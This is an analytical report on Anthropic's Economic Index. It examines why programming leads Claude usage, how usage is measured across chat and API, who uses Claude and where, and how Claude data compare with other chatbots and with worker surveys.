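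A lower requirement doesn't reduce wages equally in every occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI would make an additional 11% of the workforce eligible for the average occupation. The increase is small in occupations that require the most expertise, because few people are close to qualifying for them. They estimate that those occupations also gain the most productivity. In their main model, which combines the two effects, lower entry barriers narrowed wage gaps between occupations, but productivity gains widened them by more, so inequality rose overall.

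Workers in the same occupation may also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are better at some tasks than others. When AI takes over one task, a worker's wage depends more on how well he or she does the rest. Freund and Mann project large differences within occupations, with low earners gaining more than high earners. If AI takes over a technical writer's research tasks, a writer who draws well could earn more, while a colleague who is better at research could earn less.

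## Why does programming lead, and is its lead shrinking?

Computing was already the largest use of Claude in the first Index report, at 37.2% of conversations. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. Since then, computing's share has fallen on Claude.ai and risen in the API, partly because coding has moved from the chat window to Claude Code. Whether the overall lead has shrunk depends on how much weight each product gets.

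### Possible reasons for the lead

Programming may lead because Claude is better at code than at other work. Users seem to care about quality when they code. Anthropic found that in February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then its most capable class of models, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. But programmers may also choose Opus because they know more about the differences between models, or worry less than students about usage limits. Claude's success scores are lower on software than on personal requests, but software requests also involve longer work, so the scores don't show whether Claude is better or worse at code.

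Code also has a practical advantage because a computer can check it. Claude Code can edit a program, run its tests, read the error messages and try again without waiting for a person, but there is no equivalent test for a lawyer's memo. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, counts passing tests and saved changes to a codebase as hard evidence of success.

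Agents are also most common in software. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A tool call is a step in which the model acts, such as by running a command, instead of only writing text. Software's large share is what one would expect if automatic checks make work easier to hand over. But people also hand over work that no computer can check. Anthropic found that when Claude Code produces a blog post or article, the median session has a single prompt from the user. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, the median is 13 rounds of back-and-forth.

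The fact that code is text doesn't fully explain programming's lead. Legal and administrative work is also mostly text, yet each makes up a smaller share of Claude.ai conversations than of American jobs.

Programmers could also start early more easily because they can connect their own software to the API, while a travel agent needs a programmer's help or a finished product. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical, and computing workers are still the most over-represented group in its survey of users.

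Anthropic also builds products for programmers, and its API sample includes traffic from one of them, Claude Code. That traffic raises computing's share of the API sample, but it cannot explain how the lead began. Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, several months after the first report put computing at 37%. Claude may already have been popular with programmers by then, as Axios suggested.

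### What usage shares leave open

A group's share of usage depends on how many of its members use Claude and how often they do:

share of usage = share of users × (the group's conversations per person ÷ average conversations per person)

Programming could therefore lead because Claude has many programmers or because each programmer uses it heavily. The evidence favors the first explanation. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, computing workers' share of respondents was close to computing's share of usage, so the ratio in brackets would be about 1. The first explanation also fits Handa and colleagues' earlier finding that the occupational pattern barely changed when they counted accounts instead of conversations. Both comparisons treat coding tasks as programmers' work, although people in other occupations often do them.

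Better models, automatic testing, early adoption and Anthropic's coding products would all attract programmers to Claude and could all produce the same usage shares, so the shares alone don't explain why programmers chose it. Comparing Claude with other companies' chatbots could help isolate the effect of Anthropic's products. Following the same people over time could show whether they bring Claude more code as its models improve. But the Index covers only Claude, and until February 2026 its samples were separate snapshots.

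### Computing's share since the first report

The table shows Anthropic's published figures. The first report's data come from the winter of 2024–25, before the Index covered the API.

| Sample | Computing, Claude.ai | Computing, API | Top-ten share, Claude.ai | Top-ten share, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 37% | – | 21% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | 36% | 44% | 23% | 28% |
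| November 2025 | 34% | 46% | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 35% (newer job codes) | about 50% (calculated) | 19% | 33% |

Anthropic used the 2019 version of the O*NET occupation codes to calculate computing's February share of Claude.ai usage, and the 2010 version for earlier figures. The rise from 34% to 35% in February is therefore misleading as a sign that computing's decline has stopped.

According to the same report, computing's share had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August and risen by 14% in the API. An 18% fall from 36% gives about 30%, well below the published 35%. If Anthropic used one set of codes for that comparison, computing's share kept falling on Claude.ai over the winter. The 14% rise in the API gives about 50%, which matches the table.

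These two changes nearly cancel out, so a simple average of the two shares is 40% in both August and February. But this average is not computing's share of all Claude use. Anthropic's reports don't give the relative size of the two products' traffic, and a conversation is a different unit from an API call. If API traffic has grown faster than chat, computing's combined share has probably risen, because computing makes up a larger share of API traffic than of chat.

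The top-ten share can move differently from computing's share. On Claude.ai, it rose from 21% to 24% during 2025, while computing's share fell from its March peak. Anthropic reported that education grew from 9% to 15% over the year. That growth may have contributed to the rise in the top-ten share if many students made similar requests. By February, the top-ten share had dropped to 19%, below its level in the first report.

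### How Claude Code changes the count

Suppose a programmer wants to fix a bug. On Claude.ai, the programmer pastes in the code and discusses the error, and the whole conversation gets one label, probably the one for modifying software to correct errors. Claude Code might instead search the codebase, read several files, change one of them, write and run a test, and update the documentation. These steps reach the API as separate calls, each with its own label, so the bug fix may appear under testing, systems analysis or technical writing as well as error correction.

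Anthropic gives this as the reason the API's top-ten share stayed roughly flat between November and February while coding grew. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 API records with November's proportions, 460 would be for computing and 320 would fall on the ten most common tasks. If 80 coding calls were added, with 36 matching top-ten tasks and 44 matching less common ones, computing would rise from 46% to 50% of records, but the top-ten share would rise only from 32% to 33%.

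Coding also gets more weight because the work is split into calls. According to Anthropic, the user sends about four prompts in a typical Claude Code session, and each prompt leads to about ten actions on average. If each action takes one API call, the session creates about 40 records.

When a programmer moves from chat to Claude Code, Claude.ai loses one conversation and the API gains dozens of calls. Some of the API's increase in coding comes from counting calls instead of conversations. Computing's share of API calls would also rise if Claude took more steps per prompt, even if programmers got no more work done.

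### Holidays and new users

Other changes on Claude.ai had less to do with coding. Over the winter, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose by about as much, so work stayed at about 46%.

Winter holidays explain part of the fall in coursework. Its share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break, but Anthropic also found a fall of five points where school was in session. If every country belonged to one of these two groups, about 29% of conversations would have to come from countries on break to produce the overall fall of seven points. Coursework fell by seven points more in those countries than in the others, which would account for only about two points of the worldwide decline and leave the other five unexplained by the holidays.

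An influx of new users is a likely cause of the fall in coursework's share. Sign-ups increased around February, and the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought many first-time users. Newcomers who ask about other things lower coursework's share even if students ask as many questions as before. For this alone to lower the share from 19% to 14%, total conversations would have to grow by about 36%, with none of the new ones about coursework.

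Data from a single week may exaggerate the change, since some people who tried Claude after seeing an advertisement may not have stayed. A sample from an ordinary week during the school term would better show how much of the broadening lasted.

The broadening also involved few new tasks. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, and the share of occupations with usage for at least a quarter of their tasks stayed at about 49%. Conversations were instead spread more evenly over those existing tasks. Management tasks, for example, rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai conversations, with requests such as preparing investment memos and answering customers' questions.

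### The adoption curve

Anthropic explains the broadening with an "adoption curve", in which the first users tend to have technical skills and a specific, valuable use for the product, such as coding. As the product spreads, people with more varied interests start using it for everyday requests. Appel and colleagues had already observed that early use of a new technology is typically concentrated in a few tasks.

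The requests that new and long-standing users make fit this explanation. In February, the requests from people who had used Claude the longest, on average, included AI research and work with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Those from the newest users, on average, included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

Newcomers could make Claude.ai use more diverse overall without having especially varied interests themselves. The top ten tasks made up 22.2% of conversations by people who had joined within the previous six months and 20.7% of those by earlier users, so newcomers' use was slightly more concentrated. But the share for all users was only 19%. If both groups had the same top ten tasks, the combined share would fall between 20.7% and 22.2%. The groups' top ten tasks must therefore have differed, assuming that Anthropic calculated all three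 figures in the same way.

But new users are probably only part of the explanation. In February, 38% of conversations from people who had signed up a year earlier were personal, compared with an average of 35% for all users in November. If personal requests came mainly from newcomers, long-standing users should have been below that average. These long-standing users may have found more personal uses for Claude, or they may have moved their coding to Claude Code and kept asking personal questions in chat.

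The account also fits the earlier data poorly. Claude's user base grew during 2025, yet the top-ten share on Claude.ai rose until November, and the API share has risen in every sample since August 2025. Business usage may change differently from consumer usage, since a company can run one successful system thousands of times a day. Anthropic interpreted the API's rising concentration in 2025 as a sign that the most valuable applications still produced outsized economic value, even as models became capable of more kinds of work.

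Evidence would count strongly against the adoption-curve explanation if it showed computing's share of Claude.ai holding steady while large numbers of casual users joined. So would evidence that long-standing users broadened their own use as much as the whole platform did, which would suggest that better models or new features caused the broadening. A continued fall in computing's share would be weak support for the explanation unless Anthropic could separate it from the effect of the move to Claude Code.

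### The latest data

The June 2026 edition uses data from April and May, and is hard to compare with the earlier samples because the methods changed. Anthropic now samples continuously, combines Cowork sessions with chat, and uses a new classifier that records what Claude produced in each conversation. The main text doesn't include a top-ten share.

Under the new classification, code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, accounted for about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. Because this classification sorts conversations by output rather than task, the figure doesn't show that computing's share has halved since February. If a user asks why a program crashes and Claude explains the error, the output may count as an explanation even though the task belongs to computing. The survey comparison is closest to the old series and puts computing at roughly 30% of usage. That is near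 the February estimate, which used the older job codes, but the two may cover different mixes of products.

Counting conversations also understates how much of Claude's computing power goes to code. Anthropic found that, among work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app involved processing and generating more than three times as much text as the median, while a typical explanation involved about a fifth of the median.

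People now use Claude Code for more than programming. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic. The share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Growth in Claude Code's traffic may therefore overstate the growth of programming, though these figures exclude automated sessions, which make up a substantial part of Claude Code's activity.

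Outside software, the fastest-growing occupational groups among Claude's users are management, sales and legal work. People outside software can often get working code from Claude. In sessions that produced code, they met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software workers. If a lawyer has Claude write a script that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the Index is likely to count the work under computing. Computing's share of usage could therefore stay high even if programmers became a much smaller share of Claude's users.

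## Who uses Claude, where, and do early users keep an advantage?

Usage records contain little information about users, so Anthropic launched a monthly survey on 22 April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Each month it invites a random sample of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old, through a banner in the app or an email.

For the June edition, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and left out anyone with fewer than five. Two occupational groups were far more common among respondents than in the American workforce:

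| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of respondents | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 4% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Management | 7% | 23% | 4% |

Anthropic's figure of 4% for computing is slightly above the 3.4% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for May 2025. Workers in transportation, food preparation and construction were under-represented among respondents, and their tasks are also under-represented in Claude usage.

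### Managers' jobs and managers' tasks

Managers' share of respondents is 3.3 times their share of American jobs, but management tasks' share of sessions is only about 0.6 times managers' share of jobs. A low usage share for an occupation's tasks therefore doesn't show that its workers rarely use Claude.

Managers also write emails, analyze figures and build software, and the Index counts those sessions under other groups. The SOC classifies the heads of software teams as managers, so some managers work closely with code. Managers may also think Claude is poorly suited to managing. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, named judgment and management as abilities AI lacks.

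A study of Claude Code provides more direct evidence that managers use Claude to write software. Anthropic had Claude infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names, project documents and vocabulary, and told it not to treat coding as a sign that the user was a programmer. Claude could name an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Management was one of the five largest groups, along with computing, business and finance, arts and media, and science. In sessions that produced code, managers met the strictest standard of success slightly more often than software workers did. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent, or that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which the study counts as evidence of success.

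Managers and others also use Claude for computing, and programmers spend some of their sessions on other things. The two may roughly cancel out, so the matching 30% figures for computing don't show that programmers do all the coding.

### Who is missing from the survey

With 9,700 respondents, chance would move these percentages by less than one point. Selection is a bigger problem, because the respondents chose to take part and the five-session minimum excludes people who use Claude only occasionally. People who have Claude only through an employer's account can't receive an invitation.

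Dropping occasional users probably raises computing's share, while leaving out employers' accounts could lower it if many programmers use Claude through them. The comparison with American employment is also rough, since the respondents live in many countries.

### Women and men

Women made up only 12% of the linked respondents. The large number of programmers can't fully explain this, because even if every computing respondent were a man, women would be only about 17% of the other respondents. We can't tell from the survey whether women use Claude less, are less likely to answer the survey, or are less likely to reach five sessions.

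Anthropic also compared how women and men in similar occupations use Claude. Women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share classed as automation was 7.3 points lower. Women spent more active time in chat and more often refined work with Claude over several turns. They were only slightly less likely than men to use Claude for work.

The use of coding agents also varies within a single field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Twice as many researchers with typically male names used them as researchers with typically female names.

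Anthropic found in February 2026 that people who had used Claude longer were more likely to work through a task with it, although the company had once suspected that experienced users would automate more. Women's lower automation share therefore doesn't imply that they use Claude less skillfully.

### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

To compare places, Anthropic divides each one's share of Claude usage by its share of people of working age:

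usage index = share of Claude usage ÷ share of working-age population

Both shares are of the world total for a country and of the US total for a state. An index of 1 means that a place's share of Claude usage equals its share of the population. Denmark's index was 2.1 in November 2025, so its residents used Claude at about twice the world average rate. The figures cover only Claude.ai, and Anthropic locates conversations by IP address.

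The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the most total usage. Population accounts for some of that, so a large country can rank high in total usage even if its index is low.

### States with more programmers

Anthropic found that US states with a 1% larger share of computing workers had, on average, 0.36% more Claude usage per person. The 1% is relative, so it means 4.04% of a state's workforce instead of 4%, for example. A state with twice the average share would be expected to have about 28% more usage per person. Differences in this share account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in usage per person between states.

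Computing workers' own usage could explain nearly all of that 28%. Suppose they make up 4% of workers nationally and produce 30 of every 100 conversations. In a state with twice that share, they would produce 60. Everyone else would make up 92% of the workforce instead of 96%, and would produce 67 conversations instead of 70. The total would be 127, or 27% more than average, even if nobody in the state used Claude more than people in the same kind of job elsewhere.

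That match doesn't prove the explanation, because places with many computing workers, such as Washington, D.C., Virginia and Washington State, may also have other residents who are unusually quick to adopt new technology. Still, the rest of the workforce fits the same pattern. Anthropic compared each state's mix of occupations with the mix of tasks in Claude usage worldwide, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they become more different. States with a lower divergence tended to use Claude more. Usage also tended to be higher in states with more arts and media workers and lower in states with more transportation workers.

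### Richer and poorer countries

Income predicts Claude usage better between countries than within the United States. Anthropic found that countries with 1% more GDP per person had, on average, 0.7% more Claude usage per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income of another would have about five times the usage. Anthropic doesn't know whether income itself causes the difference, since richer countries also differ in schooling and many other ways.

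Coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, while work and personal use are more common in richer ones. Among the countries with enough data, Indonesia had the highest share of coursework. Anthropic suggests that the free plan may suit coursework better than demanding software work, and that people in richer countries may have more free time and steadier internet access for personal requests.

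This affects the occupational figures because the Index counts much coursework as teachers' work. If usage grew fastest in countries where a large share of Claude's users are students, the education group's share could rise even if no more teachers used Claude.

People in countries with low usage also tend to give Claude longer tasks and leave more decisions to it. Anthropic attributes this to an earlier stage of adoption, in which technical early adopters still dominate. If so, the average user in a poorer country is less typical of the local workforce than the average user in a richer one.

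### Are the gaps closing?

In January, Anthropic estimated that usage per person could become equal across US states in two to five years. The estimate rests on a simple model in which each state's index moves toward 1 every three months:

new index = (old index)^β

The lower β is, the faster the gap between states closes, and if β is 1, the gap stays the same. A state with an index of 2 would fall to about 1.7 in three months if β were 0.77, and to about 1.85 if it were 0.89. Important twentieth-century technologies took around 50 years to spread across the country, which corresponds to a β of about 0.99.

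Comparing August 2025 directly with November gave a β of 0.76 or 0.77. At that rate, most of the gap would close in little more than two years. But random sampling error makes convergence look faster than it is. A state over-sampled by chance in August would probably have a lower index in November even if its residents' habits stayed the same.

To reduce this problem, Anthropic predicted each state's August usage from its mix of occupations, which sampling error doesn't affect. This gave two estimates of β, 0.86 and 0.89, which imply that 90% of the gap, measured in logarithms, would close in four to five years. These estimates were less precise, and only one was statistically different from 1, at the lenient 10% level, so convergence could be much slower.

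With the February 2026 data, Anthropic's estimate rose to five years when it weighted the states and nine when it did not. The gap between states was still narrowing, as the five leading states' share of usage, adjusted for population, fell from 30% in August to 24% in February. That share would be about 10% if all states used Claude equally.

Some of this narrowing may come from programmers moving to Claude Code, which lowers the Claude.ai index most in states with many programmers. Usage could appear to even out across states even if those programmers use Claude as much as before.

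The model also assumes that every state will end up with an index of 1. As long as computing workers use Claude much more than other people, states with many of them should stay above 1. Full equality would require other occupations to catch up or the states' workforces to become more alike. Other occupations do seem to be taking up coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex grew fastest outside software development in the first half of 2026.

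Countries have not converged in Claude usage per person. Anthropic saw no clear change in the gaps between them from August to November 2025, and reported that by February 2026 the 20 countries with the most usage per person had 48% of population-adjusted usage, up from 45%. The increase is small, but there is no sign in it that poorer countries are catching up.

### Do long-standing users get better results?

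If people learn to use Claude well through practice, those who started early could have a lasting advantage. Anthropic tested for one in the February data by comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The analysis can be written as:

success = baseline + b × long-standing user + controls + error

Here *b* is the difference in success rate between the two groups. Without controls, long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

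Long-standing users might bring Claude easier tasks, so Anthropic next gave every O*NET task and every narrow type of request its own baseline, in order to compare, for example, long-standing and newer users who both ask for a company valuation. The difference in success rates fell to about 3 percentage points. Adding controls for the model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use raised it to about 4. The rise suggests that long-standing users' other characteristics, on balance, go with slightly lower success. Their greater use of Claude for work may be one of these characteristics. The results were similar when Anthropic defined long-standing users in other ways.

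The controls make it unlikely that long-standing users do better only because they choose easier kinds of task. But early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start, and the analysis can't rule this out because it compares different people instead of following the same people as they gain experience.

People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude. Imagine 100 people who joined a year ago and haven't improved since. Half succeed in 55% of their conversations and half in 75%, so the average is 65%. If 15 of the first half and 35 of the second still use Claude, the average among those who remain is 69%. Departures alone would give them a 4-point advantage over a new group like the original 100.

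The February sample may also have widened the difference, because it included many first-time users, some of whom were probably only trying Claude out. But long-standing users may attempt harder versions of the same task, which would hide part of any real advantage.

### Experience with Claude or knowledge of the subject?

Long-standing users may also know more about the subjects they bring to Claude. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could rate as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. Sessions rated novice met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, while those rated intermediate or higher met it 28% to 33% of the time. The comparison controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether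 the user worked in software.

Novices also gave up more often when something went wrong. They abandoned 19% of those sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These differences are larger than the 4-point difference in the tenure study, but the two studies define success differently and cover different products. Claude based the expertise ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes badly may make its user look less knowledgeable. Some of the relationship between expertise and success could therefore come from success affecting the rating.

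Even so, long-standing users could plausibly succeed more often because of subject knowledge rather than experience with Claude, if more of them are professionals working in their own fields. The tenure study did not control for subject knowledge.

Anthropic warns that early adoption could reinforce itself and widen inequality in the labor market. Whether newcomers can catch up depends on why early users have an advantage. If most of it comes from six months of practice, today's newcomers could catch up in six months, unless early users keep improving. If it comes from skills that early users already had, newcomers without those skills may never catch up, but starting sooner would not have helped them much.

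Learning by doing probably accounts for some of the 4 points, since people usually improve with practice, but the data don't show how much. A better test would compare each person's first month with their later months and include people who stopped using Claude. Anthropic expects to be able to separate learning from these other effects more cleanly over time.

### Does a more sophisticated prompt get a better answer?

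Anthropic also found a possible source of advantage in how people write. It averaged the reading levels of users' prompts and of Claude's responses in each country and state. The correlation between the two averages, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across Washington, D.C., and every US state except Wyoming. Anthropic concluded that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be."

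The correlation doesn't support that conclusion. It uses averages for whole countries and states, and the topics people ask about could affect both prompts and responses. If many conversations in one country are about university chemistry and many in another are about recipes, both prompts and responses will be harder to read in the first country. Rewriting a recipe request in academic language might not produce a better recipe.

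In the June edition, Anthropic reported a correlation of 0.87 across conversations, so the relationship is not only a product of averaging. But a conversation's topic can affect both its prompt and its response. On average, responses required about one more year of education to read than prompts. The difference was 2.6 years when Claude was producing images and graphics, 1.7 for apps and websites, and about zero for academic papers.

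An answer that is harder to read isn't necessarily better. A patient who asks about a diagnosis may be best served by plain language. Across countries, Anthropic found that more sophisticated prompts went with lower success rates, perhaps because educated users attempt harder tasks. Across US states, they went with higher success rates, but the relationship was no longer significant after Anthropic controlled for income and other factors. To test whether wording matters, researchers could give Claude the same requests written at different levels of sophistication and have people judge the answers without knowing which version was used.

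## Is this a pattern of AI use or of Claude's customers?

Anthropic's records come only from people and businesses that chose Claude, so they can't show how people use other AI products. Logs from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, together with surveys of American workers, suggest that programming's large share is mostly specific to Claude. The tilt toward work that needs more education is more widespread.

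### Programming in other data

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison. It matches usage data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to the same 332 work activities, which are broader O*NET categories than the tasks in the Index. The ChatGPT figures come from data that OpenAI released in February 2026, building on a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues. The Copilot figures come from *Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues.

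The economists also surveyed workers, combining four rounds of their Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. Each round reaches about 5,000 American adults under 65. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation, marked the ones that were part of their job, and then marked the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

| Source | Date | What counts as one use | Computer design | Ten largest activities |
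|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | March 2025 release | A conversation | 16.7% | 46% |
| ChatGPT | February 2026 release | A single message | 0.5% | 53% |
| Copilot | 2024 conversations | A conversation, divided if it fits several activities | 0.1% | 61% |
| Worker survey | August 2025 to May 2026 | One worker regularly using AI for one activity | 2.0% | 22% |

"Computer design" here means designing computer or information systems or applications. It is the closest match to programming in the comparison, although other activities probably include some coding. Computer design was the largest activity on Claude, while the largest on ChatGPT was editing written materials (15.1% of use) and the largest on Copilot was gathering information (23.2%).

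Some of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT comes from how the companies divide their products. The Claude data come from before Claude Code's general release, when programmers had more reason to code in the chat window. By February 2026, some ChatGPT users had probably moved their coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, and notes that leaving out Codex and the business and school products understates use at work. Microsoft also separates GitHub Copilot, its tool for programmers, from the Copilot chatbot. The table therefore compares use of chat products rather than all use of each company's AI.

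Work also makes up a smaller share of ChatGPT use than of Claude.ai use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 55% to 64% were personal. It cites Chatterji and Cunningham's worldwide estimate that 27% of ChatGPT use was for work. On Claude.ai, the figure was 46% in November 2025. But personal use can't explain ChatGPT's low figure for computer design. If the 0.5% is a share of all messages, and all of those were for work, computer design would still make up only about 1.9% of ChatGPT's work messages.

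A better comparison would use data from the same months and include the coding agents. OpenAI now publishes monthly message shares for each O*NET activity, with data up to September 2026, so the months can be matched. These data still leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Programmers among workers who use AI

Programmers stand out in the survey, but less than they do on Claude. Six of the ten occupations with the highest adoption are computing jobs or jobs managing computing, including computer programmers at 81% and software developers at 79%. Adoption is also about 80% among public relations specialists, personal financial advisors and chief executives.

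In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Computing occupations have 3.4% of jobs, so even if everyone in them used AI, they would make up only about 8% of the workers who do. To account for 34% of all use, which is computing's share on Claude.ai, they would have to use AI more than six times as much as other workers who use it. Some programmers may well do so, but Claude.ai's figure also reflects coding by people in other occupations and Claude's popularity among programmers.

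Claude had a fairly small share of the market when the Index began. Yin and Ogut report survey data from August and November 2024 in which 12% of people who used AI at work used Claude, 73% used ChatGPT and 17% used GitHub Copilot (people could name several products). A chatbot with so few of the users can have a very unusual mix of tasks without changing the national mix much.

Computing workers are therefore among the heaviest adopters of AI outside Claude too, but coding is not the largest use of other chatbots. It might still be the largest use of AI in business software that calls models directly, which the ChatGPT, Copilot and survey data don't cover.

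### Why logs and surveys disagree

Usage logs and worker surveys would give different answers even if everyone used the same chatbot. Bick and colleagues break down the number of chats about a task as follows:

chats = task's share of all work × share of its workers who use AI for it × chats per use

Suppose coding and report writing each take up 2% of all work, and half the people who do each task use AI for it. If a coding problem takes six chats and a report takes one, the log will contain six times as many coding chats as report chats. The survey will show the two tasks as equal, because it counts a programmer who relies on AI all day the same as someone who uses it regularly for a weekly report.

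Logs are therefore better for measuring how much AI activity a task generates, and surveys for measuring how many workers use AI for it. The number of chats per use may explain some of the gap between 16.7% on Claude and 2.0% in the survey. It can't easily explain why ChatGPT's share is so far below Claude's, since coding should take many messages on ChatGPT too.

The logs also differ from the survey because the software that labels chats usually has no information about the user's job. O*NET often lists an activity under its larger purpose. If an economics professor analyzes data for a paper, the work belongs under researching topics in an area of expertise, but a classifier may label it "analyze data." The same is true of editing, which most people do as part of other work, such as preparing a report or a legal document. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Bick and colleagues put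 the share of workers whose occupations list editing at 2.4%, up from 1.6% in the version that Yin and Ogut cited.

The ten largest activities account for about half of use in each company's logs but only 22% in the survey, so the concentration that Anthropic found is typical of chat logs and probably results partly from these broad labels. Claude's distribution is much closer to the survey's when computer design is excluded, because that activity alone accounts for 61% of the difference between them, measured by squared differences in the activities' shares.

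Claude usage matches ChatGPT usage and the survey more closely when activities are grouped more broadly. The correlation between Claude and ChatGPT is 0.38 across all 332 activities and 0.94 across O*NET's nine broadest categories, though with only nine categories a few large ones can dominate the result. Claude's correlation with the survey rises from 0.34 to 0.56. Its correlation with Copilot stays below 0.2 at every level, so better labels would not remove all the differences between platforms.

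The survey also has weaknesses. Its respondents come from an online panel, are weighted to match the population, and answer from memory. It leaves out activities beyond an occupation's top ten, and workers may not notice AI built into other software.

Firms also report using AI for only a few kinds of task. TechInformed describes a survey-based working paper by researchers at the Census Bureau and the University of Maryland. Among firms whose employees used generative AI for at least one kind of task, nearly 65% used it for one to three kinds. Of the firms that reported any effect on tasks, 66% reported only augmentation. By contrast, about three-quarters of Claude's API records were automation. But a firm with one automated system can produce millions of API records and still count only once in a survey.

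### Do more educated workers lead elsewhere?

The activities with the most AI use are mostly ones that educated workers do, though Bick and colleagues didn't estimate the schooling that each activity needs. Of the respondents who read documents for technical information, 61% used AI to do it. The figures were similar for preparing research reports (61%) and finding trends in data (58%). None of the respondents who drove trucks to work sites, prepared patient treatment areas or presented menus to customers used AI for those activities.

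Occupational groups follow the same pattern. Yin and Ogut's appendix lists AI use at work in late 2024 and the share of workers with a bachelor's degree for all 22 major groups. In the nine groups where more than half of workers have a degree, an average of 40% had used AI at work. In the 12 groups where fewer than 30% have one, the average was 23%. These averages ignore the groups' sizes. There are also exceptions. Construction workers, few of whom have degrees, reported more use than legal workers (35% against 20%), though the survey reached only 68 legal workers.

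A separate survey of individual American workers in 2025 shows the same pattern. Nearly 50% of people with graduate degrees used AI, compared with about half that share of people without a college degree.

Much of this lead seems to come from the kind of work that educated people do. Bick and colleagues found that the activity alone explained 11.2% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's education, age, sex and race raised this only to 12.7%, while accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. Two people doing the same work can therefore differ greatly in how much they use AI, but their education does little to predict which of them uses it more.

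AI could probably help office workers more than their reported use suggests. Based on ratings of what language models can do, Bick and colleagues predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 8% did. For customer service representatives, they predicted 61% and found 30%. They suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures or limited technical skills may keep these workers from using AI.

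If companies automate such work through the API, where office tasks are more common than on Claude.ai, the clerks may never use a chatbot. A survey of workers could then miss AI's effect on jobs that need less schooling, and make AI look more like a tool for the educated than it is.

The education finding applies to AI use in general better than the coding finding does. AI use tends to be highest in activities that require more schooling than average and among people who have more schooling than average. The tasks in Claude usage require an estimated 1.2 more years of schooling than the average task in the economy, but the survey gives no reason to expect the same gap for other AI use, because that number depends on which tasks people tried with Claude and on Anthropic's model of schooling.

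### How platform selection distorts exposure scores

Who uses a platform also matters for research on employment. Economists often give each occupation an exposure score, a number for how much of its work AI can do or help with, and then test whether employment has changed more in occupations with high scores. Some of these scores draw on chat logs, including Anthropic's own measure, observed exposure. Yin and Ogut argue that a score built this way mixes what AI can do in a job with how common that job is on the platform. Their model is:

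E(o,p) = ψ(o,p) × E(o) + η(o,p) + u(o,p)

E(o) is the true exposure of occupation *o*, and E(o,p) is the score a researcher gets from platform *p*. The factor ψ is the over-representation ratio, the occupation's share of usage divided by its share of jobs. The term η is the error from seeing an unusual selection of the occupation's tasks, and u is random error.

Suppose AI could do 60% of a programmer's work and 50% of a clerk's, and the ratio is 10 for programmers and 0.7 for clerks. Ignoring the two error terms, their scores are 6.0 and 0.35. The programmer's score is about 17 times the clerk's, even though the programmer's true exposure is only 1.2 times as high. Collecting more conversations from the same platform would not correct this distortion, because the ratios would stay the same.

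To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut ran one employment analysis many times, changing only the exposure score. They used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey from 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million observations of workers:

employment = β × exposure × (1 after 2022, otherwise 0) + occupation, state and year effects + worker characteristics + error

The coefficient β is the change in employment after 2022 in an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average, compared with one with average exposure. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. The "combined" score, like observed exposure, multiplies Claude usage by ratings of what a language model could do with each task.

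| Source of the exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, December 2024 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
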